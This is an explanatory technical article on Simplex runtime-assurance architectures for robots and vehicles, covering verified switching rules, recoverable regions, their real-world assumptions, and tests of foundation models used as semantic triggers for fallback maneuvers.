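# Simplex safety architectures in which a foundation model decides when a robot switches to its fallback

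## What is a Simplex architecture, and what does it guarantee?

A Simplex architecture is a control system with two controllers and a switch between them. The *advanced controller* runs the machine most of the time, and may be a neural network or anything else too complex to verify. The *baseline controller* is simpler and usually slower or clumsier, but its designers have proved that it keeps the machine safe if it takes over in any of a known set of states. The *decision module* monitors the machine and switches to the baseline controller before the machine can leave that set. Engineers have applied the design to aircraft, factory processes, power networks and mobile robots. It is a form of runtime assurance, which means checking an unverified system while it operates.

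In the classic design, the decision module is a small verified program that compares quantities such as position and speed with a boundary. In some recent robots, a foundation model (a large neural network trained on broad data such as text and images) does part of this job, because position and speed don't reveal some dangers, such as a fire on a drone's landing pad. How much of the guarantee still holds depends on what it was originally based on.

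### Origins

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the design in the 1990s at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, with factories in mind. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes plants that kept outdated software because changing it was too risky. In one anecdote, a line manager refused to install a better process that a research department had shown to work in a pilot plant, because the last attempt to change the code had stopped production. The standard protection at the time was to run copies of a program on several computers and take a majority vote. This protects against broken hardware but makes upgrades harder, a problem Sha and his colleagues called the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the majority outvotes the improvement, and if they upgrade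 the majority, one bug can bring down the system.

Sha and colleagues solved this by letting the redundant programs differ, as long as each meets the same requirements. An oxygen mask and a pressurized cabin, for example, both keep an airline passenger alive. Similarly, an old, trusted controller can protect a system from faults in a new one. To demonstrate this, the group balanced a pole upright with a motor and a personal computer, and invited the audience to rewrite the control software while it ran, including by adding any bugs they wanted. They reported that the changes could improve the control but never degrade it. In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) then applied the design to a vapor-deposition process from semiconductor manufacturing.

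Sha summarized the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity" in a 2001 paper of that name. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation under Sha's supervision, described the design more generally as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explained it through sorting, the clearest example. Suppose a programmer has a verified but slow sorting program and a fast one that nobody can verify. A small verified wrapper lets the fast program rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter items, and then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead.

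A steering command is harder to check than a list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is correct. Sha's solution was to accept the command if the simple controller can still handle the state that follows. The Boeing 777 works on this principle. Its normal flight software is new and complex, while its secondary controller is based on control laws that the 747 had used for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the plane should stay within the envelope that the secondary one can stabilize. A baseline controller can be cruder. In the automatic ground-collision avoidance system that *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) uses as an example, it performs a fixed maneuver, rolling the aircraft and then pulling up.

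### The switching rule and its proof

The *safe set* S contains all states of the machine that satisfy the safety requirements. The *recoverable region* R is a part of S. If the baseline controller takes over anywhere in R, the state stays in R forever. R is smaller than S because machines have inertia. A robot ten centimeters from a wall and moving toward it at two meters per second has not hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) defines the two sets this way, but uses "admissible" for safe.

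The decision module acts once per control period, a short fixed interval of length T. At the start of a period it reads the state x and the command u that the advanced controller proposes. Write Reach(x, u) for the set of all states the machine could pass through in the next T seconds under that command, counting every disturbance the designers allow for. The switching rule is then:

Allow u if Reach(x, u) ⊆ R. Otherwise the baseline controller acts.

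If the machine starts in R, this rule always keeps it in R, and therefore in S. The proof is by induction over control periods. Assume the state is in R at the start of a period. If the decision module allowed the advanced controller's command, the rule ensures that every state the machine can pass through during the period lies in R. Otherwise, the baseline controller runs from a state in R, and the state stays in R by the definition of R. Either way, the next period also starts in R. Mehmood and colleagues use the same two cases to prove safety for groups of robots in which each robot has its own switch.

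The argument holds however the advanced controller chose its command, even if that controller is badly trained or under an attacker's control. The proof is void if the designers claim too large an R, but if they can prove only a small one, the decision module will interrupt the advanced controller in many states where nothing was wrong, which reduces performance.

### A robot and a wall

Take a warehouse robot that drives straight at a wall at v = 2 m/s, its top speed. Its brakes deliver a deceleration of at least a = 2 m/s², its control period is T = 0.1 s, and d is the free distance ahead. The baseline controller simply brakes. It needs v²/(2a) = 1.0 m to stop, so a state is recoverable when d ≥ v²/(2a). But the robot may cover another vT = 0.2 m before the decision module gets its next turn. The module can therefore let the advanced controller hold its speed for one more period only if

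d ≥ vT + v²/(2a) = 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2 m,

and it must switch at the first reading below 1.2 m.

If successive readings are 1.45 m, 1.25 m and 1.05 m, the command may still pass at 1.25 m, because the robot will be at 1.05 m at the next reading and can stop from there. At 1.05 m the decision module switches to the fallback, and the robot halts 5 cm short of the wall. A module that tested only the present state would have let the command pass at 1.05 m, because the robot could still stop from there, and would have started to brake one period later, at 0.85 m. The robot would then have hit the wall at about 0.77 m/s.

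The limit also depends on the command. If the robot can go faster than 2 m/s and the advanced controller commands an acceleration of 1 m/s², the robot covers 0.205 m in the period and ends it at 2.1 m/s. It then needs another 1.1025 m to stop, so the switch must now fire below 1.3075 m.

### How engineers compute the recoverable region

For braking in a straight line the region follows from school physics. Most machines need heavier tools, and three are common.

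A *Lyapunov function* is a quantity, much like energy, that falls along every path the machine takes under the baseline controller. The states where it is below a chosen level therefore form a region the machine cannot leave while that controller is running. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a Furuta pendulum, a pole that a motor balances at the end of a rotating arm. The advanced controller was a small neural network and the baseline a standard linear controller. The region is the ellipsoid xᵀPx < 1, where the state x consists of two angles and their speeds, and the matrix P was optimized to make the ellipsoid as large as possible. Computing xᵀPx took less than half a microsecond. When someone pushed the pole hard, the neural network drove it toward instability, and the monitor switched in time for the baseline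 controller to recover it.

That system does not quite follow the rule. Nesti and colleagues write that the guarantee requires predicting the state one step ahead, but their module tests only the present state. They left the prediction out because computing time was tight and their ellipsoid was much smaller than the true region. This works if the true region extends far enough beyond the ellipsoid to contain one period's movement. It always did in their experiments, which is good evidence but not a proof. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* that the stability a Lyapunov function proves does not ensure safety, since a delivery robot can converge to its path and still clip an obstacle on the way. The designer has to remove the unsafe states from the region and make sure that the robot cannot leave what remains.

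A *barrier function* h is positive inside the recoverable region and zero on its edge. The baseline controller must never let h fall below zero. For the warehouse robot, we can use h = d − v²/(2a). Mehmood and colleagues switch when h is smaller than the fastest rate at which it can currently fall, times the control period. At a constant 2 m/s, h falls at 2 m/s, so the margin is 0.2 m and the robot switches below 1.2 m, as before. Under the acceleration of 1 m/s², h initially falls at 3 m/s, which puts the switch at 1.3 m. This is 7.5 millimeters too late because the rate grows during the period. Higher-order terms can close such gaps. Damare, Roy and Smolka (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, derive the switching condition automatically from a Taylor expansion of the barrier. They tested this on a microgrid, a small local power network,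 run by a neural controller, and the microgrid stayed safe even when they attacked the controller.

*Reachability analysis* computes an outer bound on all the states a machine can reach. It can capture irregular regions that no ellipsoid fits, but it takes much more computing time. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) showed that part of the computation can run on small embedded processors during operation. For an inverted pendulum, the verified region was more than twice as large as with the earlier method. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that expands the region during operation. When the advanced controller proposes a command that would leave the known region, the baseline controller takes over. The system then tries to prove that the baseline controller could have kept the machine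 safe from the state the command would have led to. If the proof succeeds, the system adds that state and all those reachable from it to the region, and allows the same command next time. If the proof fails, the system looks for a short sequence of commands that leads back into the known region. One of the paper's case studies is a self-driving car on a race track.

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) combine several of these tools for a wheeled robot that must stay within one meter of its path. They first prove that a small ellipsoid around the path is safe, then extend it cell by cell with reachability analysis, separately for each range of path curvature. This takes about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the baseline controller. While the robot drives, the decision module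 only looks up the regions for the curvatures just ahead. It can also choose between two baseline controllers, one that recovers from more states and one that recovers more quickly. With both available, the advanced controller could drift slightly farther from the path before the switch fired, 0.44 m on average against 0.41 m or 0.39 m with only one.

Many of the controllers in such systems use *model predictive control* (MPC). At every control period, the computer searches for the best sequence of commands over a short horizon, say the next 20 periods. It uses a model of the machine to predict where each sequence leads from the current state, adds up penalties for things like delay and energy use, and discards any sequence that breaks a constraint, such as a minimum distance to a wall. The machine carries out only the first command, then measures its state and plans again, so that errors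 in the model do not accumulate. A designer can also require each plan to end in a state where the machine can safely remain, such as a standstill. MPC often works well but is hard to verify in advance, which is one reason *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2022) replaces the advance proof of the baseline controller with checks at runtime.

### What the proof assumes

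The induction depends on five assumptions, each of which can fail on a real machine: the model of the machine's dynamics is correct, disturbances have known bounds, the reading of the state is accurate, the decision always comes on time, and the safety requirement is written in terms of the state.

The proof of R and the prediction of Reach(x, u) both rely on the model. Maderbacher and colleagues criticize many papers for skipping the hard part by assuming a verified baseline controller and a correct switch. Even when that work is done, the proof covers only the model, not the robot. Jäger and colleagues measured the difference in their 2026 experiments. They deliberately reversed the advanced controller's steering and had the decision module predict one control period (0.05 s) ahead, as the theory prescribes. In 4,000 simulated runs using the same equations as the proof, the robot never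 strayed more than 0.98 m from the path, within the 1 m limit used in all the tests. They then moved to a more realistic simulator with wheel slip and sensor noise, and to the physical robot, where they also tried longer predictions. The figures are the worst results across all the settings they tried on circular paths.

| Prediction | Largest deviation, realistic simulator | Largest deviation, physical robot |
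|---|---|---|
| 1 period (0.05 s) | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 5 periods (0.25 s) | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 10 periods (0.5 s) | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 15 periods (0.75 s) | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

The one-period rule is provably safe in the model, but it let the real robot end up more than eleven meters off its path. Only the longest prediction worked in every setting, and that safety margin was found by trial. Adding wheel slip, actuator delay and acceleration limits to the model would restore a proof of safety, but the group leaves that to future work. With a prediction of 12 periods, the robot also completed three runs on an urban test track under a neural network trained on human driving, and never deviated more than 0.41 m.

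Disturbances cause the same kind of problem. If the warehouse floor is wet and the brakes deliver 1.5 m/s² instead of 2, the robot needs 1.33 m to stop, so switching at exactly 1.2 m leads to a collision at about 0.63 m/s. The designer can also prove safety for a wet floor, but must anticipate it, and every extra allowance shrinks the recoverable region even when the floor is dry.

Errors in the measured state are easy to allow for when they have a known limit. If the distance sensor can be wrong by up to 10 cm, the robot should switch 10 cm earlier. Errors in quantities that the system has to estimate are harder to handle. Jäger and colleagues' decision module estimates the curvature of the path ahead by fitting a circle through nearby waypoints. If it uses too few waypoints, noise triggers needless switches, but if it uses too many, the fit smooths over sharp bends and the module can miss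 a switch it should have made.

Timing matters because the rule covers only one period ahead. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) states that safety holds only if the baseline controller and the decision module run correctly in every control cycle, so a crash of the operating system they run on is enough to remove the guarantee. For this reason, Nesti and colleagues ran the neural network and the safety functions in two isolated virtual machines on the same chip. The longest round trip they measured on the pendulum was 3.98 milliseconds, against a deadline of 4. Jäger and colleagues' module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, of the 50 available. Neither group proved that its longest measured time is an upper limit. The warehouse robot travels 0.2 m in each missed period, so a decision that took two seconds would have to begin 5 m from the wall instead of 1.2 m.

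The last assumption is that safety can be expressed as a condition on state variables, such as a distance, a speed or an angle, because S is a set of states. Maderbacher and colleagues go further than most and allow requirements with deadlines, of the form "whenever this happens, that must follow within t seconds", but "this" and "that" are still inequalities between numbers the system tracks. Even looser rules miss some dangers. In a second test, with a rover in a corridor, Nesti and colleagues replaced equations with zones around the vehicle, monitored by a laser scanner. The rover slows down when something enters the outer two zones and stops when something enters the innermost. A cardboard box thrown in front of the rover triggered a stop within a tenth of a second. The scanner registers only that something is there and how far away it is, so it would have treated a box of fireworks the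 same way. Nesti and colleagues mention detectors for unfamiliar inputs as another possible trigger for the switch, but leave them to future work.

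## Why let a foundation model decide the switch, and how does it do so?

A *semantic hazard* is a danger that depends on what the things in a scene mean, as well as on where they are and how fast they move. A laser scanner that cannot tell a cardboard box from a box of fireworks will miss it. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an air taxi that has located its landing pad with high confidence and is able to land there, but the building is on fire. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes real cases in which Tesla cars braked for pictures of stop signs on roadside billboards, and others in which the autopilot disengaged because a truck ahead was carrying traffic lights that were not in use. At sea, a diver-down flag means that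 people are under the water nearby, so a boat has to keep clear of water that looks empty. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built for such cases.

No test on position and speed can detect these dangers. Suppose the air taxi is twice in exactly the same state x, once above a burning roof and once above an intact one. A decision module that reads only x gets the same input both times, so it must either allow both landings or forbid both. A larger recoverable region or a better model of the aircraft would not help, because x does not include whether the roof is burning. The designers could add a sensor and include the pad's temperature in x, and the classic method would then work for fire. But Sinha and colleagues argue that there may always be hazards engineers did not think of, however many special-purpose detectors they train.

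The billboard is also awkward because no component has failed. The car's camera software correctly finds a stop sign, and cars should obey stop signs. Elhafsi and colleagues call such cases semantic anomalies, unusual combinations of things that are ordinary on their own. They suspected that the usual detectors of unfamiliar input would overlook these anomalies, and tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator. The simulated car met 50 anomalies: stop signs on billboards, trucks carrying traffic lights, and oddities such as an elephant in the next lane. Twice a second, an object detector turned the camera image into a list of objects with a few words of context, and text-davinci-003, an OpenAI language model of the time, reasoned about whether anything on the list could confuse the car.

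The language model caught 92% of the anomalies. A detector that measures how uncertain the perception network is caught 30%, and one that measures how far an image lies from normal images caught 48%. The language model also raised false alarms on 22% of normal observations, against 7% and 21% for the other two. The scoring was generous, since a single alarm while the anomaly was in view counted as a catch. However, most of the errors came from the object detector, which sometimes took a real stop sign for a picture of one. With correct scene descriptions, the language model caught all 50 anomalies and its false alarms fell to 8%.

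The older detectors still catch errors that a language model misses. Elhafsi and colleagues also tested how well each monitor caught mistakes by the car's own object detector. The language model caught 9% of them and the uncertainty detector 80%, at similar false-alarm rates.

### Unusual, dangerous, and what to do

A *semantic trigger* is a learned model that signals for a switch when it classifies the scene as dangerous or unfamiliar. Designers can have the model make up to three decisions: whether the scene is unusual, whether it is dangerous, and which fallback maneuver the robot should carry out. Each decision needs separate tests because a model can be good at one and poor at another.

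Many unusual things are harmless. In one of Sinha and colleagues' drone flights, a keyboard on the ground was new to the robot but did not make landing unsafe. Familiar things can also be dangerous in combination. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a walking robot on a building site that has seen people and ladders before, but could injure a person on a ladder. A robot can also fail when nothing in the scene is unusual. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), which concerns robot arms run by large neural networks, points out that some failures come from inconsistent commands and have no visible cause.

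"Unusual" is ambiguous. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. No safety claim covers a Chinese sign, because it lies outside the conditions the car was designed for. A rare European sign lies inside those conditions, but the network may never have learned it from the few examples in its training data. A monitor that compares the scene with past observations may flag both signs, but it cannot distinguish between the two problems.

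Whether something is dangerous can also depend on what the robot is doing. In *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) therefore judge the scene and the action together. They note that a car should drive on past a stop sign on a billboard rather than brake for it, but should brake for a charged fire hose across the lane.

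### The two stages of AESOP

Sinha and colleagues' system, AESOP, splits the work between two models. The *fast detector* decides at every control step whether the scene is unusual. The *slow reasoner*, a generative language model that takes seconds to answer, runs only when the scene is unusual, and decides whether it is dangerous and which fallback to use.

The fast detector needs a record of normal experience, so the engineers collect observations from operations in which the robot performed well. For each observation, an object detector lists the objects in the camera image, with context such as "on the red box". The group found that an object's name alone was not enough, because it does not capture how the object relates to the robot and to the other things around it. The software inserts the list into a fixed text that also describes the robot, its current task and the monitor's job.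 An embedding model, which is a type of language model, then converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The N vectors e₁, …, e_N form the store D.

While the robot operates, the same steps turn the current scene into a vector e_t. Its anomaly score is

s(e_t; D) = −max over all e_i in D of (e_i · e_t) / (‖e_i‖ ‖e_t‖).

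The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. The formula finds the most similar past experience and reverses the sign of its cosine, so a perfect match scores −1 and less familiar scenes score higher. In their main tests, Sinha and colleagues used the five most similar experiences instead of one.

The threshold τ comes from the same store:

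τ = the smallest q for which at least a share α of the e_i in D satisfy s(e_i; D without e_i) ≤ q.

Each stored vector has to be left out of its own comparison, since it would otherwise match itself and score −1. With α = 0.95, the setting in the main tests, about 5% of the normal experiences would count as anomalies. The detector flags the current scene if s(e_t; D) > τ. The calculation of τ uses no real anomalies, so it doesn't measure how many the detector will miss.

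Christensen and colleagues applied the rule to harbor scenes, with 1,000 stored images of normal scenes. Their threshold corresponded to a cosine similarity of 0.7625. The boat carries on if the closest stored image has a similarity of 0.80 to the new scene, and raises an alarm if the similarity is 0.70.

After an alarm, the slow reasoner receives a description of the scene and a list of the available fallbacks. It outputs 0 if the robot should continue, or a number from 1 to d to select one of the d fallbacks, such as landing in a field. While the reasoner runs, the robot follows a plan that keeps these fallbacks reachable.

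The slow reasoner checks only the scenes that the fast detector flags, so it can cancel a false alarm but cannot catch a danger the detector missed. It can also cancel a justified alarm. If the fast detector flags 95% of dangerous scenes and the slow reasoner recognizes 89% of those, the pair catches only about 85%. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) describes a similar pair of models for robot arms, in which a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text) separates real failures, such as a spilled cup, from harmless novelties, such as someone walking past in the background. The vision-language model removed false alarms but added a few misses.

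### How well AESOP's detectors worked in 2024

Sinha and colleagues first tested the two models on scenes described only in text. They wrote 1,551 scenarios for a warehouse robot sorting objects on a conveyor belt, 840 for a self-driving taxi and 18,400 for an air taxi. Each scenario was a short list of objects that were either all normal or included an anomaly, such as a leaking bleach bottle on the belt or a rooftop on fire.

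The air taxi was the hardest case. The fast detector classified 94% of scenes correctly with Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter embedding model, and 93% with MPNet, which is more than sixty times smaller. GPT-4, asked directly whether a scene was anomalous, reached 75%, or 86% when it wrote out its reasoning first (*chain of thought*). The comparison favored the fast detector, because its store covered nearly every normal concept in the test, while GPT-4 had to infer what was normal for this aircraft. The group considered it unreasonable to put that much experience into GPT-4's prompt, but newer models accept much longer prompts, so the result could be different today. The detector's accuracy fell when its store was less complete, because the differences between normal and anomalous scenes can be subtle. For example, a swarming flock of birds was anomalous for the air taxi, although a flying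 bird was normal.

For the slow reasoner, the group used only anomalies, some dangerous and some not. For example, a fighter jet should make the air taxi abandon its route, but a plane on a known flight path should not.

| Slow reasoner (air taxi) | Dangerous anomalies caught | False alarms on harmless anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with chain of thought | 89% | 10% |
| GPT-4, immediate answer | 65% | 6% |
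| GPT-3.5 with chain of thought | 82% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5, immediate answer | 97% | 54% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 52% | 46% |

Llama 2 did little better than chance. GPT-4 made no errors in the easier warehouse scenarios. Both tests scored only the model's choice to continue or fall back, not its choice of fallback, which Sinha and colleagues say needs further analysis.

The third test reused the CARLA scenes with billboards and trucks, and checked only whether detectors could recognize an unusual scene. Every anomaly in it called for an intervention, so the test could not show whether a detector mistakes harmless anomalies for dangerous ones. The group compared text-based detectors against CLIP, a model that can embed an image directly, and GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images.

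| Detector (CARLA) | Input | Anomalies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral embeddings | text | 95% | 5% |
| MPNet embeddings | text | 69% | 5% |
| CLIP embeddings | image | 86% | 5% |
| GPT-4V with chain of thought | image | 89% | 10% |
| Mistral embeddings, unfamiliar routes | text | 96% | 19% |
| CLIP embeddings, unfamiliar routes | image | 99% | 57% |

The last two rows come from an ablation, a test that removes one ingredient to see how much it matters. In the main test, the store included normal images from the same roads on which the anomalies later appeared. The ablation removed all images of those roads, as if the car were driving somewhere new. CLIP's false alarms rose from 5% to 57%. Its embeddings mix what a scene means with what it looks like, so it often flagged ordinary streets as anomalies when the car had not seen them before. The text detector's performance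 dropped less, because a list of objects leaves out most of what makes one street look different from another.

The text detector also has a weakness, because it depends on the object detector's list being right. For the main test, Sinha and colleagues corrected the object detector's mistakes by hand. With the uncorrected lists, even Mistral was at most 70% accurate. They attribute this partly to the simulator, whose images differ from the photographs used to train the object detector, and they expect real scenes to be easier. The method therefore reached 95% with nearly perfect perception, which the complete system did not have.

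### Newer tests of whether a scene is unusual

Christensen and colleagues ran the closest repetition of the fast detector's test. Instead of using an object detector, they had GPT-4o summarize each camera image in one sentence, which an OpenAI model then embedded. The detector flagged all ten of their anomalies, which included a dock on fire and floating containers, and about 4% of 100 normal images. Ten anomalies are too few to measure the miss rate well, since a detector that misses a quarter of all anomalies would still flag all ten about once in eighteen tries. The anomalies were also edited images, and more conspicuous than a swarm of birds.

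*Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less favorable result for AESOP's detector on 240 runs of a real robotic crane. The anomalies were knocks to the load and motors that had lost some or all of their speed. Detectors were scored by average precision, which is 1 for a perfect detector and was 0.17 for random guessing. AESOP's detector scored 0.47 when motion-capture equipment tracked the crane accurately, and 0.24 when ordinary cameras did. A physics simulation of the crane, which flags movements that differ from its predictions, scored 0.77 with motion capture. AESOP was not designed for this task. A slow motor hardly changes the description of a scene, so a robot with a semantic trigger still needs the classic decision module to monitor its motion.

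### Newer tests of whether a scene is dangerous

Ganai and colleagues' system makes this judgment without waiting for a slow model. Before the robot sets out, or while it is working normally, a large model lists about ten things that could go wrong in the robot's surroundings, such as "Near Human" or "High Temperature". An embedding model turns these phrases into vectors. The system then treats a scene as dangerous if its description is closer to one of the phrases than nearly all known safe descriptions are.

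They compared this with direct questions to generative models, using data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction. The best embedding model caught 82% of the dangerous scenes and raised false alarms on 2% of the safe ones. OpenAI's o4-mini caught every dangerous scene but had a 30% false alarm rate, and GPT-4o caught 89% with a 60% false alarm rate. However, the results depended heavily on the choice of embedding model. Two others caught only 59% and 51%, and the best model was different in each of the three settings the group tried. An engineer who has to choose a model before seeing any dangerous scenes should therefore expect worse results than the best figure.

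Most of the tests from 2026 used open models small enough to run on or near a robot, so they do not show what the largest current models can do. In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters was right about what is safe in a given setting 91% of the time and about what is unsafe 85% of the time. The 12-billion-parameter version scored 83% and 67%. *HazardArena* (2026) used pairs of scenes, one safe and one dangerous. From text alone, two models of different sizes caught most of the dangerous scenes but also raised false alarms on 30% and 25% of the safe ones, which suggests that they were reacting largely to alarming words. When they could also see the scene, the false alarm rates fell to 15% and 14%.

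Small models both overestimate and underestimate risk. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) found that they tend to overestimate it in the home. More worryingly, *BD-HazardVLM* (2026) found that a model with 8 billion parameters recognized none of the 58 most severe cases in a set of road scenes from Bangladesh. The same model rated the severity of hazards correctly in 61% of the images, the best result of the models tested.

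Adejumo and colleagues found a similar imbalance in November 2026, using Qwen3.8, an open model with 27 billion parameters. They generated 315 short videos of cars in situations like the billboard and the fire hose, some with the right reaction and some with the wrong one, and used 235 of them in their main test. They first gave the model part of each video, without the outcome, and had it output what a driver should do. The model then compared this with what the car did. It detected 77% of the wrong reactions, with false alarms on 12% of the right ones. When it judged each video in a single step, it detected 54%, with false alarms on 7%. They broke down the errors for a variant with nearly the same overall accuracy. It detected 65 of 70 cases in which the car reacted to something harmless, but only 19 of 40 in which the car ignored a real hazard, and the other 21 would be missed switches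 in a safety switch.

### Newer tests of which fallback to choose

Christensen and colleagues measured how well a model chooses a fallback separately from how well it understands the scene. They used 40 harbor images, ten each with a diver-down flag, a person in the water, a fire and a warning sign. The fires and signs were edited into real photographs. Software overlaid each image with up to 15 numbered paths across open water, and a vision-language model had to choose one or hold position. At least eleven people per image marked which choices were acceptable and which was best.

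The models described the scenes well. Another GPT-5 model judged how well they recognized the hazard, explained why it mattered and proposed a sensible response in words, and the best, a version of GPT-5, scored 0.87 out of 1. Choosing a path was harder. The best model picked an acceptable path in 68% of the scenes, and one that people considered among the best in 48%. Always holding position would have been acceptable in 45% of the scenes, and always taking the path farthest to the right in 50%. With only 40 scenes, the margins of error overlap, so the model's advantage over these rules is likely but not certain.

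Some of the bad choices began with the model failing to recognize a hazard. Across all the models tested, 64% of the answers about diver-down flags fell into the worst quarter for understanding, compared with 1% of those about fires. Often the model mistook the flag for a buoy or did not mention it. Some of these answers still recommended slowing down and keeping clear, which is sound advice in almost any harbor, so an operator who read only the recommendation could easily have believed that the model had recognized the flag.

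## What happens to the guarantee when the switch is learned?

A semantic trigger can replace the verified test in a Simplex architecture, work alongside it, or supply numbers that the test uses, such as road friction. The model's output is m, where m = 0 means that the advanced controller may continue. As before, R is the recoverable region, and Reach(x, u) is the set of all states the machine could pass through in the next control period from state x under the proposed command u.

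| Design | Rule for allowing u | Holds whatever the model outputs | Depends on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | m = 0 | nothing | all of safety |
| Add | m = 0 and Reach(x, u) ⊆ R | the state stays in R | protection from semantic hazards |
| Parameterize | Reach(x, u) ⊆ R, both computed with values θ from the model | safety for a machine and a road that really have the values θ | whether θ is right |

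### Replacing the verified test

The classic proof works because every allowed command has passed a test showing that it keeps the machine in R for one more period. If m = 0 is the only condition, an allowed command may take the machine out of R. One missed switch is then enough to break the induction, because the baseline controller's proof starts from a state in R. In the warehouse example, if the trigger does not fire at the 1.05 m reading but fires correctly one period later, the robot hits the wall at about 0.77 m/s.

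A small error rate can also make a collision likely over many approaches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a learned trigger has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing the last safe moment on each approach, independently of the others. Over 1,000 approaches, the chance of at least one collision is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

A statistical check gives a weaker guarantee when the planner can retry. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, consider a planner that submits another command whenever the check rejects one, as many learned planners do. If the check wrongly admits 5% of dangerous commands and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 40% after ten dangerous candidates and 92% after fifty. This can happen even if the planner isn't malicious. If the errors always occur together, the chance stays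 at 5%, while in the worst case it reaches 50% after ten candidates. The designer usually doesn't know how the errors are related, so an error rate measured on single commands is little help in predicting how often dangerous commands will get through when the planner can retry.

### Learned switches before foundation models

Researchers had trained switches for years before anyone used a language model to decide when to switch. They wanted better performance, because a verified test can be slow to compute and can interrupt the advanced controller too often.

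Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a switch for a simulated six-rotor drone that had to stay inside a box of airspace. The fallback turned off the rotors and opened a parachute, so the switch could act only once per flight. Without protection, random winds pushed the drone out of the box in about a quarter of flights. During training, the switch received a penalty of 1 when the drone left the box and an adjustable penalty α when it opened the parachute. At first it opened the parachute in every flight, so it got no training data from completed missions. The group solved this by starting training with flights in which a simple rule opened the parachute at a fixed distance from the edge. The trained switch then consistently achieved a better trade-off than that rule between leaving the box and opening the parachute.

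Lazarus and colleagues did not prove that their learned switch was safe. They used a weighted sum of a few measurements, such as distance to the edge, velocity and wind, because they thought a neural network would be too hard to verify in this role, but they left the safety analysis of the complete system to future work. The reward is also designed to allow some risk. It penalizes opening the parachute, so even a perfectly trained switch will let the drone fly on when the chance of leaving the box is small enough.

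Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to a proof by making the penalty for an unsafe state too large for any reward to offset. For a system with n states, a largest reward per step of r_max and a discount factor γ below 1, they set the penalty to

−r_max / (γⁿ(1 − γ)).

The discounted rewards of a run total at most r_max/(1 − γ). In a deterministic system with n states, a fixed switching rule that ever reaches an unsafe state does so in fewer than n steps, because after that the run only repeats earlier states. The penalty, even after discounting, therefore outweighs any reward the run could earn. Every unsafe rule has a negative total and every safe rule has a total of at least zero, so the optimal rule is safe if a safe one exists.

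The theorem covers the optimal rule, but a trained neural network may not find that rule. It fell short in two of the five simulated scenarios, where a switch based on reachability analysis kept the advanced controller in command more of the time. For training, the group also replaced n with the maximum length of a run, 150 or 400 steps, so the argument no longer covers longer runs. Even so, the learned switch had no safety violations in 100 randomized runs of each scenario, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3% per scenario at 95% confidence. With aircraft flying among obstacles, it left the advanced controller in command 89% of the time, compared with 48% for the reachability-based switch, which also had no violations.

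Other designs gave up more of the classic structure. In *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems*, Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues (2019) blended the two controllers' commands, in proportions set by reinforcement learning, to avoid sudden jumps, which in a pacemaker can make a patient dizzy. Their small camera-guided car left its track 60% less often than under the neural network alone, and drove faster. They recommend the method only for systems that can tolerate some violations. This restriction is necessary because the recoverable region assumes that the baseline controller's command takes full effect. If the warehouse robot blended full braking equally with a command to hold its speed, it would decelerate at 1 m/s² instead of 2 and need 2 m to stop instead of 1 m. Recovery RL, on which *MESA* (2021) builds, learns both the risk estimate that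 triggers the switch and the controller that takes over, so neither has a proof.

### Adding the trigger to the verified test

Suppose the decision module keeps its verified test and allows u only if Reach(x, u) ⊆ R and m = 0. Otherwise the baseline controller acts. The original guarantee still holds, because both cases of the classic induction still hold. An allowed command has passed the verified test, and the baseline controller still takes over only from states in R, whether the test or the model caused the switch.

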